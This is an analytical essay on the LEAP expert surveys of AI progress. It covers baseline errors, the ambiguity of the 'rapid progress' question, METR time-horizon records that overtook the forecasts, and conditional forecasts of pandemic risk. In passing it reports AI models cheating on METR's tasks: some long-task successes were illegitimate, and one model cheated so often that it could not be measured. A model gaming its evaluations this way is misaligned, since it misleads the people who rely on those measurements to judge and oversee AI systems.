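- If they thought in added percentage points, they expected an increase of 18 − 2 = 16 points. Starting from 4.1%, that gives 20.1%, or about 20%.
- If they ignored the baseline and worked from something else, such as how many jobs involve writing or programming, they would still have said 18%.

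The survey doesn't show which of these the experts did, and different experts probably did different things. The choice matters a great deal. The typical expert gave a 75% chance that the 2030 share would be 28% or lower, so a forecast of 37% would have been well outside the range they considered likely, while a forecast of 20% would have been close to the one they gave.

A share can't keep growing by the same factor indefinitely, because it can't exceed 100%. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, and on the simplest such curve the odds, rather than the share, grow by a constant factor. Going from 2% to 18% multiplies the odds by about 10.8. Multiplying the odds for 4.1% by the same factor gives a share of about 31%, which is still above the typical expert's 75% quantile.

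The survey page told respondents that the 2.0% baseline was the average of the study's range, 1.3–5.4%, but the average of those two numbers is about 3.4%. The organisers had taken the range from a newer version of the study than the one they used for the baseline. An expert who noticed this and used 3.4% was forecasting growth by a factor of 5.4. Applying that factor to 4.1% would give 22%.

The paper's abstract describes 18% as roughly four times the current level. That is correct with the revised baseline, but respondents who believed the 2.0% figure were forecasting a ninefold increase. A reader who sees only "four times" could conclude the experts expected much slower growth than they did. Murphy and colleagues disclose the baseline change in the paper's notes.

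The revision could also affect scoring. The organisers plan to settle the question with a later edition of the same study, using the average if that edition reports a range. If later editions keep the method that gave 4.1%, the institute will compare forecasts made on the old scale with outcomes on the new one. Forecasters who relied on the baseline would then look too cautious for a reason unrelated to their judgement about AI. If no suitable study exists, the organisers will ask the panel to estimate the true value at the time, so experts could be scored against their colleagues' best guess.

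At least one other baseline contained an error. A table of employment figures gave the 2024 total for a group of blue-collar jobs as 4.53 million instead of the correct 4.18 million. Respondents who compared the totals for 2023 and 2024 would have calculated growth of 11%, although the line below the table correctly gave 2.67%.

For FrontierMath, the organisers raised any forecast below the 19% baseline to 19%, reasoning that the best score so far can't fall. If an expert gave 15% as the 25th percentile for the end of 2025, the analysis used 19%. This correction is sensible, but the question's rules allowed the organisers to adjust or disqualify a score if a model had trained on the problems, so a low forecast could in principle have expressed doubt about the record itself. The effect on the results was small, since all the organisers' checks together changed or removed less than 1% of forecasts.

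A larger problem is that the correction only compares forecasts with the score shown in the survey. That score dated from 16 April 2025, before the first survey opened. In August, after the experts had answered, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 29%. A year-end forecast of 24% passed the organisers' check but was now too low, as were the median forecasts of at least a quarter of the experts, which were 27.3% or less. Updating the baseline for every survey doesn't guarantee that it is current. The third survey gave the best score as 24.8% as of September 2025, even though Murphy and colleagues themselves report the 29% from August.

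The experts' median forecast score for the end of 2025 was 31%, twelve points above the baseline. One respondent reasoned in added points, explaining a high forecast by noting "jumps of around 5 points on this benchmark every couple of months". Others pointed to the much larger jumps on an older mathematics test. These comments show that people on the panel used the past in different ways, though it would be risky to infer from them how experts approached the work-hours question.

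Showing everyone the same figures has a drawback even when the figures are right. Murphy and colleagues warn that it makes forecasts less independent, which could weaken the benefit of averaging many people's views. When a figure is wrong, as it was for work hours, everyone receives the same error, and adding people to the panel doesn't correct it.

The survey's interface may add to the effect. Respondents can type in their forecasts or drag points on a chart of the historical data, and those points need starting positions. By November 2025 the institute had tested different starting positions and planned to publish the results. Such a test can show whether people stay close to a number on the screen, but not whether they would have multiplied or added from a different historical baseline.

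### Uncertainty and disagreement

Experts gave widely different answers despite seeing the same baselines. A quarter of them put the AI-assisted share of work hours in 2030 at 9% or less, and another quarter put it at 30% or more. Many were also unsure of their own answers. The organisers separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty by estimating a full probability distribution for each expert and then combining the distributions.

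An expert gives only three quantiles, so the organisers fit a smooth curve through them. For percentages and other quantities with a minimum and a maximum, they use a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between two limits. The variance of the combined distribution then has two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

For example, suppose one expert's distribution has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and another's has a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 15 points. Their variances are 25 and 225, which average 125. Each mean is 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance of the means is 100. The total variance is 225, of which individual uncertainty accounts for 56% (125/225) and disagreement for 44%.

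Across all the LEAP questions that asked for quantiles, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation in forecasts and disagreement between experts for 51%. The split varied by question and date. For work hours, individual uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variation in forecasts for 2025 but 53% for 2030, so disagreement's share was larger for the later date. For the share of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs, disagreement accounted for 59% of the variation in forecasts for 2027 and 2030, but 52% for 2040.

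These percentages depend on how honestly and carefully people state their uncertainty. If experts are overconfident, their ranges are too narrow and the 49% is too low. The organisers also have to guess the shape of each distribution below the 25% quantile and above the 75% quantile, where half of the probability lies.

Misunderstandings inflate measured disagreement, because when two experts read a question differently, the calculation treats the gap between their answers as disagreement about the future. LEAP's organisers dropped a question about AI in school lessons because respondents had interpreted it in opposite ways. In the reef study, group discussion let people catch misreadings before their final estimates. LEAP members answer alone and in a few minutes, so misreadings can go unnoticed until somebody reads the results.

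### The dispute over "rapid progress"

One of the most widely quoted LEAP results comes from the first survey, which described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. In the "moderate" scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days. In the "rapid" scenario, it outperforms every freelance software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in months or less.

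The organisers then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched AI progress. The average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. The paper originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

Critics pointed out online that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. One critic used a simplified example with only two outcomes, "rapid" and "not rapid", to show how far the predicted share and the probability could differ for a respondent who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress.

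Suppose first that the organisers had asked for the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. The respondent thinks this is 90% likely if progress really is rapid and 20% likely if it isn't. The answer should be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

The question asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid". A respondent might see a 23% chance of rapid progress and expect 49 people on a panel of 57 to choose "rapid" if it happens and 11 if it doesn't. The expected number is then 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11, or about 20 people, so the respondent should answer 35%. (The critic's text gives 13 instead of 11, but the published results follow from 11.)

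The best answer depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, which LEAP uses for single estimates, it is the expected value, 35%. If the organisers scored answers by their absolute distance from the outcome, it would be the median, 11 people, or about 19%. The organisers told respondents that they would use a method that rewards truthfulness by comparing respondents' answers with one another, but according to a note in the paper, no question in the first three surveys is settled that way. Respondents would therefore have struggled to work out the best answer even if they had wanted to.

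We can also work backwards from the example. If a respondent understood the question, expected the panel to vote as in the example and answered 23%, their own probability of rapid progress, p, must satisfy p × 49/57 + (1 − p) × 11/57 = 0.23, which makes p about 6%. The published average of 23% could therefore reflect an average belief of about 6% if everyone answered the literal question, or 23% if everyone misread it as a question about probability. The voting assumptions are invented, so the 6% is not an estimate of what experts believe, but the gap between the two figures shows that the misreading matters.

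Some people certainly misread the question. One superforecaster who took part later said so, and the organisers had themselves described the result as a probability. The three scenarios total roughly 900 words, which would take around four of the eight minutes a typical expert spent on each question. The exact wording of the question appeared three pages before the end of the scenarios, so respondents had read a lot of other text since seeing it.

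The organisers asked about votes so that forecasts could be scored objectively even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was "rapid". The wording also lets an expert with unusual opinions predict what colleagues will conclude. The critic accepted that scorable questions are useful but wanted the survey to ask experts directly for their own views as well. Without that question, an answer of 50% could mean either that the expert thinks rapid progress is as likely as not or that they have no faith in the panel's judgement.

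By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the paper and its online announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. In the corrected text, the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but how respondents understood the question is still unknown. The correction affects one of the 18 questions in the first three surveys and doesn't affect the forecasts of test scores, electricity use or investment.

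Critics also objected that the slow scenario, which includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, was far too ambitious for the lowest option. One of the paper's authors replied that the "best matching" wording made this option cover anything slower, and that some panel members thought the slow scenario had already happened. The organisers had tried versions of the question with a section on what AI could already do, but a longer survey introduces other errors. Without that section, respondents had no common baseline. An expert who thought AI had already reached the slow scenario and one who thought AI would not reach it by 2030 could both have predicted that most of the panel would choose "slow".

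## Two surveys in which new results overtook the forecasts

Two later LEAP surveys asked experts to forecast records that AI models broke within weeks. In the fourth survey, the median expert expected the best score on a hard coding test to reach 33% by the end of 2030, and a model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. In the eighth, experts forecast METR's longest time horizon for the end of 2026. Three days before the survey's deadline, METR published a figure already close to their median.

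A record score on a test can't fall, so when a new record is set, anyone can rule out any forecast below it. Deciding what to forecast instead is harder, especially when the test has few difficult problems.

### Five problems out of fifteen

The fourth survey ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. One question asked respondents to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), the most difficult part of a collection of programming contest problems. The test's maintainers keep adding new problems so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

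The Forecasting Research Institute's public summary includes starting values for several other questions in the survey, but not for this one. According to a comment below the institute's post, when the survey went out, the four leading models had each solved one of 15 problems, and no other model had solved any. The record was therefore about 6.7%, though respondents may have seen a different figure.

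Each problem in a set of 15 is worth 6.7 percentage points, so no model can score exactly 14%. Two solutions give 13.3% and five give 33.3%. In effect, the median expert expected the record to rise from one problem to two during 2026 and to five by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 raised it directly from one to five.

Scores on such a small set also depend heavily on luck. Suppose the 15 problems are a random sample of hard contest problems. A model that can solve 20% of all such problems would solve three of the 15 on average, but about 16% of the time it would solve five or more. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of hard problems it could solve runs from about 12% to 62%.

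Luck matters even more for a record, because only the best result counts. If four companies each had a model that solved 20% of hard problems on average, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one model solved five or more of the 15 would be 1 − 0.836⁴, or about 51%. The real chance would be lower, since models tend to fail on the same problems. Still, someone who expects a typical leading model to solve 14% of hard problems should forecast a record above 14%.

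New problem sets give models more chances to score well by luck. The institute points out that GPT-5.2's successors could do worse on a later set, but the answer to the survey question will still be at least 33%.

A commenter on the post argues that progress was smaller than it looked, because the four earlier leaders had already solved three different problems between them and GPT-5.2 added only two. That is a fair point about how many problems were newly solved. But the earlier total combines four models, while GPT-5.2 solved five problems by itself. Comparing five with three therefore understates the improvement, though comparing five with one, the score of a single earlier leader, may overstate it.

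The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, which is correct for the question as written. The forecast for 2026 was at least 19 points too low, and half of the experts had given central forecasts for 2030 no higher than a score already achieved. But five solved problems are much weaker evidence of how far the experts underestimated the models' general coding ability. Some panel members had expected much faster progress, including the quarter of superforecasters who predicted at least 60% by 2030.

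No panelist could have used the GPT-5.2 score, so this case can't show whether people revise their forecasts well when new results come out. The eighth survey came closer to testing that.

### A new record before the survey closed

The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would achieve by the end of the year, given a baseline of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

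The baseline was only a few days old when the survey opened. METR added Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 15 April, according to its update log. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that reproduces values from METR's data file, lists that model's 80% horizon as about 90 minutes. The best earlier model on the page, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 70 minutes. If the institute had sent the survey a week or two earlier, the baseline would probably have been 1.2 hours instead of 1.5.

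The baseline also described the best published measurement, which can lag well behind the best model. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and it skips some models. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so panel members could have known about the model before METR published a horizon for it.

AI companies may have reached the experts' year-end forecast before the survey opened. According to Metavert, METR judged in a 19 May report covering mid-February to mid-March that the best models inside AI companies probably had 80% horizons of 3 to 4 hours. Panel members outside the companies would have had to guess this from public hints, and those inside may have skipped the question.

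The public summary does not include the number of people who answered before 8 May, the number who revised afterwards, or any comparison of early and late answers. The three medians therefore mix forecasts made with and without the new record, in unknown proportions.

The public's median forecast was 3 hours, so at least half of the public respondents gave a central forecast of 3 hours or less, which was below the record by the time the survey closed. Most of them had probably answered before 8 May or hadn't heard the news. The experts' median was above the record, so we can't tell from it how many experts left an impossible forecast in place.

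Summaries of LEAP surveys can also leave out context that changes how a result looks. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the full report on the fifth survey differs greatly from the institute's short post about it. Good Judgment has a stake in that dispute because it sells superforecasters' predictions, and the post said AI would soon overtake top human forecasters.

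If the institute recorded when each answer was given, it could compare people who first answered just before 8 May with those who first answered just after. Panel members didn't choose the publication date, so the two groups should be fairly similar. But only three days remained after the update, and people who answer at the last minute may follow AI news less closely than those who answer right away. Comparing each person's answers before and after the news would avoid that problem, but would cover only people who revised their answers.

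### How fast the experts expected the record to rise

The experts' median implies that the 80% horizon would double about every seven months, which is almost exactly the long-run rate in METR's original 2025 paper. There are 255 days, or 8.4 months, from 20 April to 31 December. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in that time takes log₂(3.4/1.5) = 1.18 doublings, or one every 8.4/1.18 = 7.1 months.

More recent measurements pointed to faster growth. In January 2026, when it introduced its current set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Metavert gives a later fit of 129 days, or 4.2 months, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. METR describes the trends at 50% and 80% as very similar, so the same rate gives a rough forecast for the 80% horizon:

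- At one doubling every 129 days, the record would reach about 6 hours by the end of 2026.
- At 158 days, the slow end of the interval, it would reach 4.6 hours.
- At 104 days, the fast end, it would reach 8.2 hours.

All three figures are above the panel's medians. They also include growth only from 20 April, although METR fits its trend to model release dates and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February. Ten months of growth from February would give nearly 8 hours. However, METR might not finish evaluating a model released in December before the year ended.

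A statistical reanalysis published in October 2026 gives a reason to expect slower growth at this level. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

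METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, in late 2025, was 27 minutes. If earlier leaders were also in the range where difficulty hardly changes, their horizons could have grown quickly without a similar gain in ability. Extending that growth from 1.5 hours would then give too high a forecast. But the 50% horizon kept rising quickly well beyond 30 minutes. In the METR estimates that Lee lists, it rose from 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 six months later. Even allowing for the large uncertainty in the second figure, no slowdown was visible when the survey opened.

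The experts may have expected a slowdown, given more weight to the older trend, or stayed near the baseline. Their median fits all three explanations.

Another question in the same survey asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave this an even chance of happening by 2030. The median year was 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours at the end of 2030 takes 1.23 doublings in four years, or one every 39 months, compared with one every seven months during 2026.

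These two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because someone might expect rapid growth followed by a long stall, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. But a simple extrapolation from METR's new record gives far earlier dates. Starting from 3.1 hours on 8 May, the horizon would reach 8 hours around the end of October 2026 if it doubled every 4.2 months, and around the end of February 2027 if it doubled every 7.1 months.

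### Revising a forecast after a new record

Within 18 days of the survey's opening, the record horizon had risen most of the way to the experts' forecast. An expert who kept a median forecast of 3.4 hours after 8 May was predicting growth of only 10% in almost eight months. At that rate, the horizon would take nearly five years to double.

The smallest possible revision is to remove the values the new record has ruled out. The public summary doesn't give the experts' quartiles for this question, so the example below uses an invented forecaster.

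Suppose her median is 3.4 hours, her 25% quantile is 2.6 hours, and her forecast is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the horizon follows the usual bell curve. She then gave a 41% chance to values below 3.1 hours, which are now impossible. Her new median splits the remaining 59% in half, so it is the value that she originally gave about a 30% chance of being exceeded, which is 4.2 hours.

That revision is probably too small, because removing the impossible values takes into account how high the new record is but not how early it came. Before the news, our forecaster already thought there was a 59% chance that the record would reach 3.1 hours by the end of December. She has now learned that it got there by early May, which is much more surprising.

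She could instead restart the trend from the new record, with 7.8 months left in the year. The table compares the results.

| Revision | Median for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 hours |
| Remove values below 3.1 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Restart from 3.1 hours, doubling every 7.1 months | 6.6 hours |
| Restart from 3.1 hours, doubling every 4.2 months | 11 hours |

The right choice depends on whether the jump added to the progress she expected this year or brought it forward. Suppose companies release record-breaking models at unpredictable times, every 7.1 months on average, and each one doubles the horizon. An early release then doesn't make the next one any less likely, so she should still expect about 1.1 more doublings, which gives roughly 6.6 hours. But if she expected only one major release in 2026 and it has now happened, she should expect little further growth, and her forecast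 should stay near 3.1 hours.

Several companies were competing and more than seven months remained, so it was reasonable to expect further releases. A forecast well above 4.2 hours seems more sensible, though to reach 11 hours a forecaster would have to assume the fast trend and be fully confident that the jump was real.

Another forecaster might have started from METR's faster trend and predicted 6 hours. He would have expected the record to double by late August, so the May result was early for him too. But if he trusts a trend fitted to many models more than the latest result, he may hardly change his forecast. A small revision from 6 hours would be easier to defend than a small revision from 3.4 hours. Anyone judging how well experts updated would need to know how they reached their original forecasts, as well as how much they revised them.

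### How reliable the new record was

METR's estimate of 3.1 hours was very uncertain. The table gives values from METR's data file, as listed by Metavert.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 95% interval for the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 27 minutes to 2.8 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 52 minutes to 2.7 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 1.6 to 6.7 hours |

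The intervals for Gemini and Mythos Preview overlap. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, two equally capable models would produce a gap at least this large in favour of Mythos Preview about 6% of the time. However, METR ran both models on the same tasks, so some errors probably affected both estimates and cancelled out in the comparison. Mythos Preview was very likely better, but by an uncertain amount.

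A record result tends to overstate a model's true horizon, because a lucky measurement is more likely to be the highest. This weakens the case for restarting a trend from the record. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 2.5 hours, a trend restarted from there and doubling every seven months would reach about 5.3 hours by the end of the year instead of 6.6.

The table also shows that the leading model can depend on the success rate. Opus 4.6 had nearly twice Gemini's horizon at 50% but a shorter one at 80%. METR's fitted curve can be written as

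chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance, (t/h)ᵇ must equal 1/4. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If b is 0.6, it is about a tenth. Gemini's figures are close to the first case and Opus 4.6's to the second, which means that Opus 4.6 succeeded on some very long tasks but was less dependable on shorter ones.

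Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and only five take 16 hours or more. METR's warning about values above 16 hours applies to Mythos Preview's 50% horizon but not directly to its 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. But METR reads both numbers from the same curve, so a few successes or failures on very long tasks can change the curve's slope and move the 80% horizon too.

The human completion times for long tasks are also less reliable than those for short tasks. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR, that more of them are guesses. Some of the recorded successes also come from models cheating. Metavert reports METR's finding that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

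METR sometimes changes its methods, so a published record can later be revised down. In March 2026, it fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons, which lowered them by up to 20% (METR, 2026). A 20% cut to Mythos Preview's 80% horizon would bring it to about 2.5 hours, below all three of the panel's medians. The changes were larger in January, when METR introduced its current tasks and GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

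A change of method could also push the record past the experts' forecast without any new model. METR bases most human times only on successful attempts, which may make hard tasks look quicker than they are. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts would raise models' horizons by 28–47%. If the same adjustment applied to Mythos Preview, its 80% horizon would rise to between 4.0 and 4.6 hours.

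METR itself thinks its human times are probably too long for a different reason. The people it hires know less about the tasks than professionals who do equivalent work every day. Correcting for this would lower the horizons.

Growth rates are much less sensitive to these choices, because an error that doubles every model's horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecast of METR's published number can be accurate even if the number is badly wrong, as long as METR makes the same error until the question closes. The forecast can turn out wrong if METR changes its method between the baseline and the outcome, much as the St. Louis study did for work hours.

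Problems with measurement kept METR from adding any models to its page between 8 May and early October, while companies went on releasing them. By early October, it had published no horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. In June it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated so often that its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable and gave no 80% figure.

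On 20 November, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that these abilities were becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that called for judgement, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. If the Forecasting Research Institute uses the new tasks to settle its question, part of any rise since April could be due to the change in tasks.

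Beating a forecast of METR's measure is also weak evidence of how much ordinary work AI can do. METR's tasks have clear instructions, and computers can score them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that this makes the tasks unrealistic, and that the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative group.

AI agents have succeeded much less often on real work at OpenAI than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Several months earlier, Mythos Preview had an estimated 80% success rate on METR's three-hour tasks. Success on OpenAI's tasks ranged from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing the code that runs the models.

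The two sets of tasks are too different to compare exactly, but the gap helps explain why an expert might doubt that AI could handle hours of work reliably. Some panel members may have let that doubt influence their forecasts of METR's number. It would be a poor basis for those forecasts, even if it were a reasonable view of AI at work.

### How the panel's long-term views changed

The eighth survey also repeated a question from the first about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panel members spread their probability over a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans is at level 10.

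Among the experts and superforecasters, 264 people answered both times.

| Group | First survey, mean level | Eighth survey, mean level | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, closing roughly half of the gap between them. In the first survey, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level. By the eighth, they most often chose "technology of the century", with 43% selecting it. The share of experts who chose it rose from 38% to 53%.

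Over the nine months, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their original forecast, while 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. Large changes were almost as common downwards as upwards, even though everyone had lived through the same rapid progress. Some of those changes may reflect new arguments or evidence. Others may be noise, since people who no longer remember their original answer can easily give a different one without having changed their minds. The institute could estimate the noise by asking some people the same question twice within a few days.

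The average rise of 0.20 levels may be reasonable, even though it looks small compared with the growth in AI's measured abilities over the same period. Someone who already expected AI to matter as much as electricity by 2040 would have expected impressive results along the way, so only progress beyond that should have raised their forecast. Faster progress on coding tasks is also weak evidence about society in 2040, which depends on regulation, costs and how readily people adopt the technology as well.

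The Forecasting Research Institute opened its next survey on 19 May, eight days after the eighth had closed. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes this survey, which covered catastrophes, cybercrime and the decline of democracy. The institute didn't follow up on the time-horizon record straight away.

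## Forecasts made in advance for evidence that had not yet arrived

Organisers can ask a panel in advance how each possible result would change its estimates, so that they don't have to survey it again after every new result. The answers are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some other event has happened. For example, before METR's record arrived during the eighth LEAP survey, the organisers could have asked what people would forecast for the end of the year if the horizon reached three hours by mid-May.

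The Forecasting Research Institute had already collected forecasts of this kind about the risk of epidemics. One of the results it asked about arrived roughly two months after the survey ended, although most of the panel didn't expect it until after 2030.

### A survey of epidemic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, reports forecasts from 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters about the effects of large language models (LLMs). According to TIME, they gave their forecasts between December 2024 and February 2025. Most of the experts had doctorates, and the organisers found them through leading biology laboratories, think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who attend such workshops may worry more about AI than other biologists do, but *We don't know how concerned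 experts are about engineered pandemics* describes the sampling as far less biased than that of an earlier survey of people already concerned about existential risks.

In the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, respondents first estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then re-estimated it under 13 scenarios in which language models had reached some level of ability. Respondents had to imagine an evaluation in the first quarter of 2026. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving laboratory problems.

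| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline risk) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

Experts gave the 0.4% for the influenza scenario, where the risk without safeguards was 1.25%. TIME's article and the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* both mention the 0.4% after the 1.5%, which can make it seem that safeguards would reduce the risk from 1.5% to 0.4%.

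Most experts expected AI to reach the levels in the scenarios between 2030 and 2040. In April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top virologists. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 answered 43.8% of the test's questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. TIME reports that one of the study's co-authors had been testing AI systems on these questions, but the forecasters didn't know that.

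### What the two probabilities imply

By the law of total probability, an expert's overall estimate must be an average of the estimates they would give with and without the test result, weighted by how likely the result is:

overall risk = P(result) × risk with the result + P(no result) × risk without it

The institute's summary doesn't include how likely experts thought the virology result was by early 2026. Suppose an expert gave it a 5% chance. Using the median figures from the table, 0.3% = 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × r, where r is the risk without the result, so r is about 0.24%. The expert's estimate should rise by 1.2 percentage points, from about one in 333 to one in 67, if the result arrives, but fall by only 0.06 points if it doesn't.

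The same equation limits how likely the expert could have thought the result was. At a 20% chance, the result would contribute 0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%, which is the entire overall estimate and leaves no risk in a world without the result. Someone who gave both median answers must therefore have put the chance below 20%, and probably well below. An expert who thought the result was 90% likely and kept the 1.5% would have needed an overall estimate of at least 1.35%.

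This calculation assumes that both probabilities come from one person, and the median experts on the two questions may have been different people. But it shows why the 0.3% forecast was out of date by April 2025. The forecast was made much lower by the chance that AI would not match the virologists, and by then AI had matched them.

### Why the new estimate is not simply 1.5%

An expert who had planned to move to 1.5% shouldn't necessarily have done so in April 2025, because the result came a year earlier than the scenario assumed. An early result is evidence about the speed of AI progress in general, but it may also suggest that the test was easier than people thought.

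A hypothetical expert illustrates how timing matters. She gives fast AI progress a 10% chance and ordinary progress a 90% chance. She puts the epidemic risk in 2028 at 1.8% if progress is fast and 0.13% if it is ordinary, for an overall risk of about 0.3%. She also thinks AI has a 40% chance of matching the virologists by early 2026 if progress is fast, and a 1% chance if it is ordinary.

If AI matches them by then, her probability of fast progress rises to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.009), or 82%, and her risk estimate rises to 1.5%. These are the panel's median figures. If she gave the result a 15% chance of arriving as early as April 2025 under fast progress and 0.1% under ordinary progress, its arrival that early raises her probability of fast progress to 94% and her risk estimate to 1.7%.

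If she decides instead that the test is a weaker indicator of dangerous abilities than she had assumed, her estimate should end up below 1.5%. Because the survey question specified only a result, we can't tell from the answers which of these revisions an expert would make after learning when and how the result came about.

Several conditions can also come true together. The institute thinks AI had probably met a second of its 13 conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. But experts estimated the risk for each condition separately. If both tests measure much the same ability, passing the second adds little to the risk, so multiplying the two increases would count the same evidence twice.

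The invented expert also shows why a conditional probability is not a causal effect. She thinks the epidemic risk depends only on whether AI progress is fast. The virology result raises her estimate fivefold only because it is a sign of fast progress. If a company trained its models to fail the virology test and changed nothing else, the risk would stay the same.

TIME's headline read "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". Some experts may well have believed that AI advice of this quality would itself cause most of the increase, but the question didn't separate that effect from everything else they would infer from the result.

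The ninth LEAP survey, from May and June 2026, contains a clearer sign of such inferences. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, assuming either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. For 2026, the median expert predicted losses of $25 billion in the slow scenario and $31 billion in the rapid one. The state of AI in 2030 can't cause crime in 2026, so experts must have inferred something about 2026 from the 2030 scenarios. The institute claims only that its scenarios "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress.

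The same caution applies to safeguards. A government that requires companies to screen orders may also be better at stopping outbreaks, so the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% could overstate what screening and model safeguards would achieve by themselves. An official choosing a policy needs to know the effect of adopting it. Organisers could ask experts to forecast that effect directly, by telling them to assume that a government adopted the safeguards for reasons unrelated to the level of risk.

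Conditional forecasts are useful when a forecast might change what people do. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads policymakers to impose social distancing, which prevents many of those cases. Forecasting cases separately with and without the policy avoids this problem, but only the forecast whose condition comes true can be compared with an outcome.

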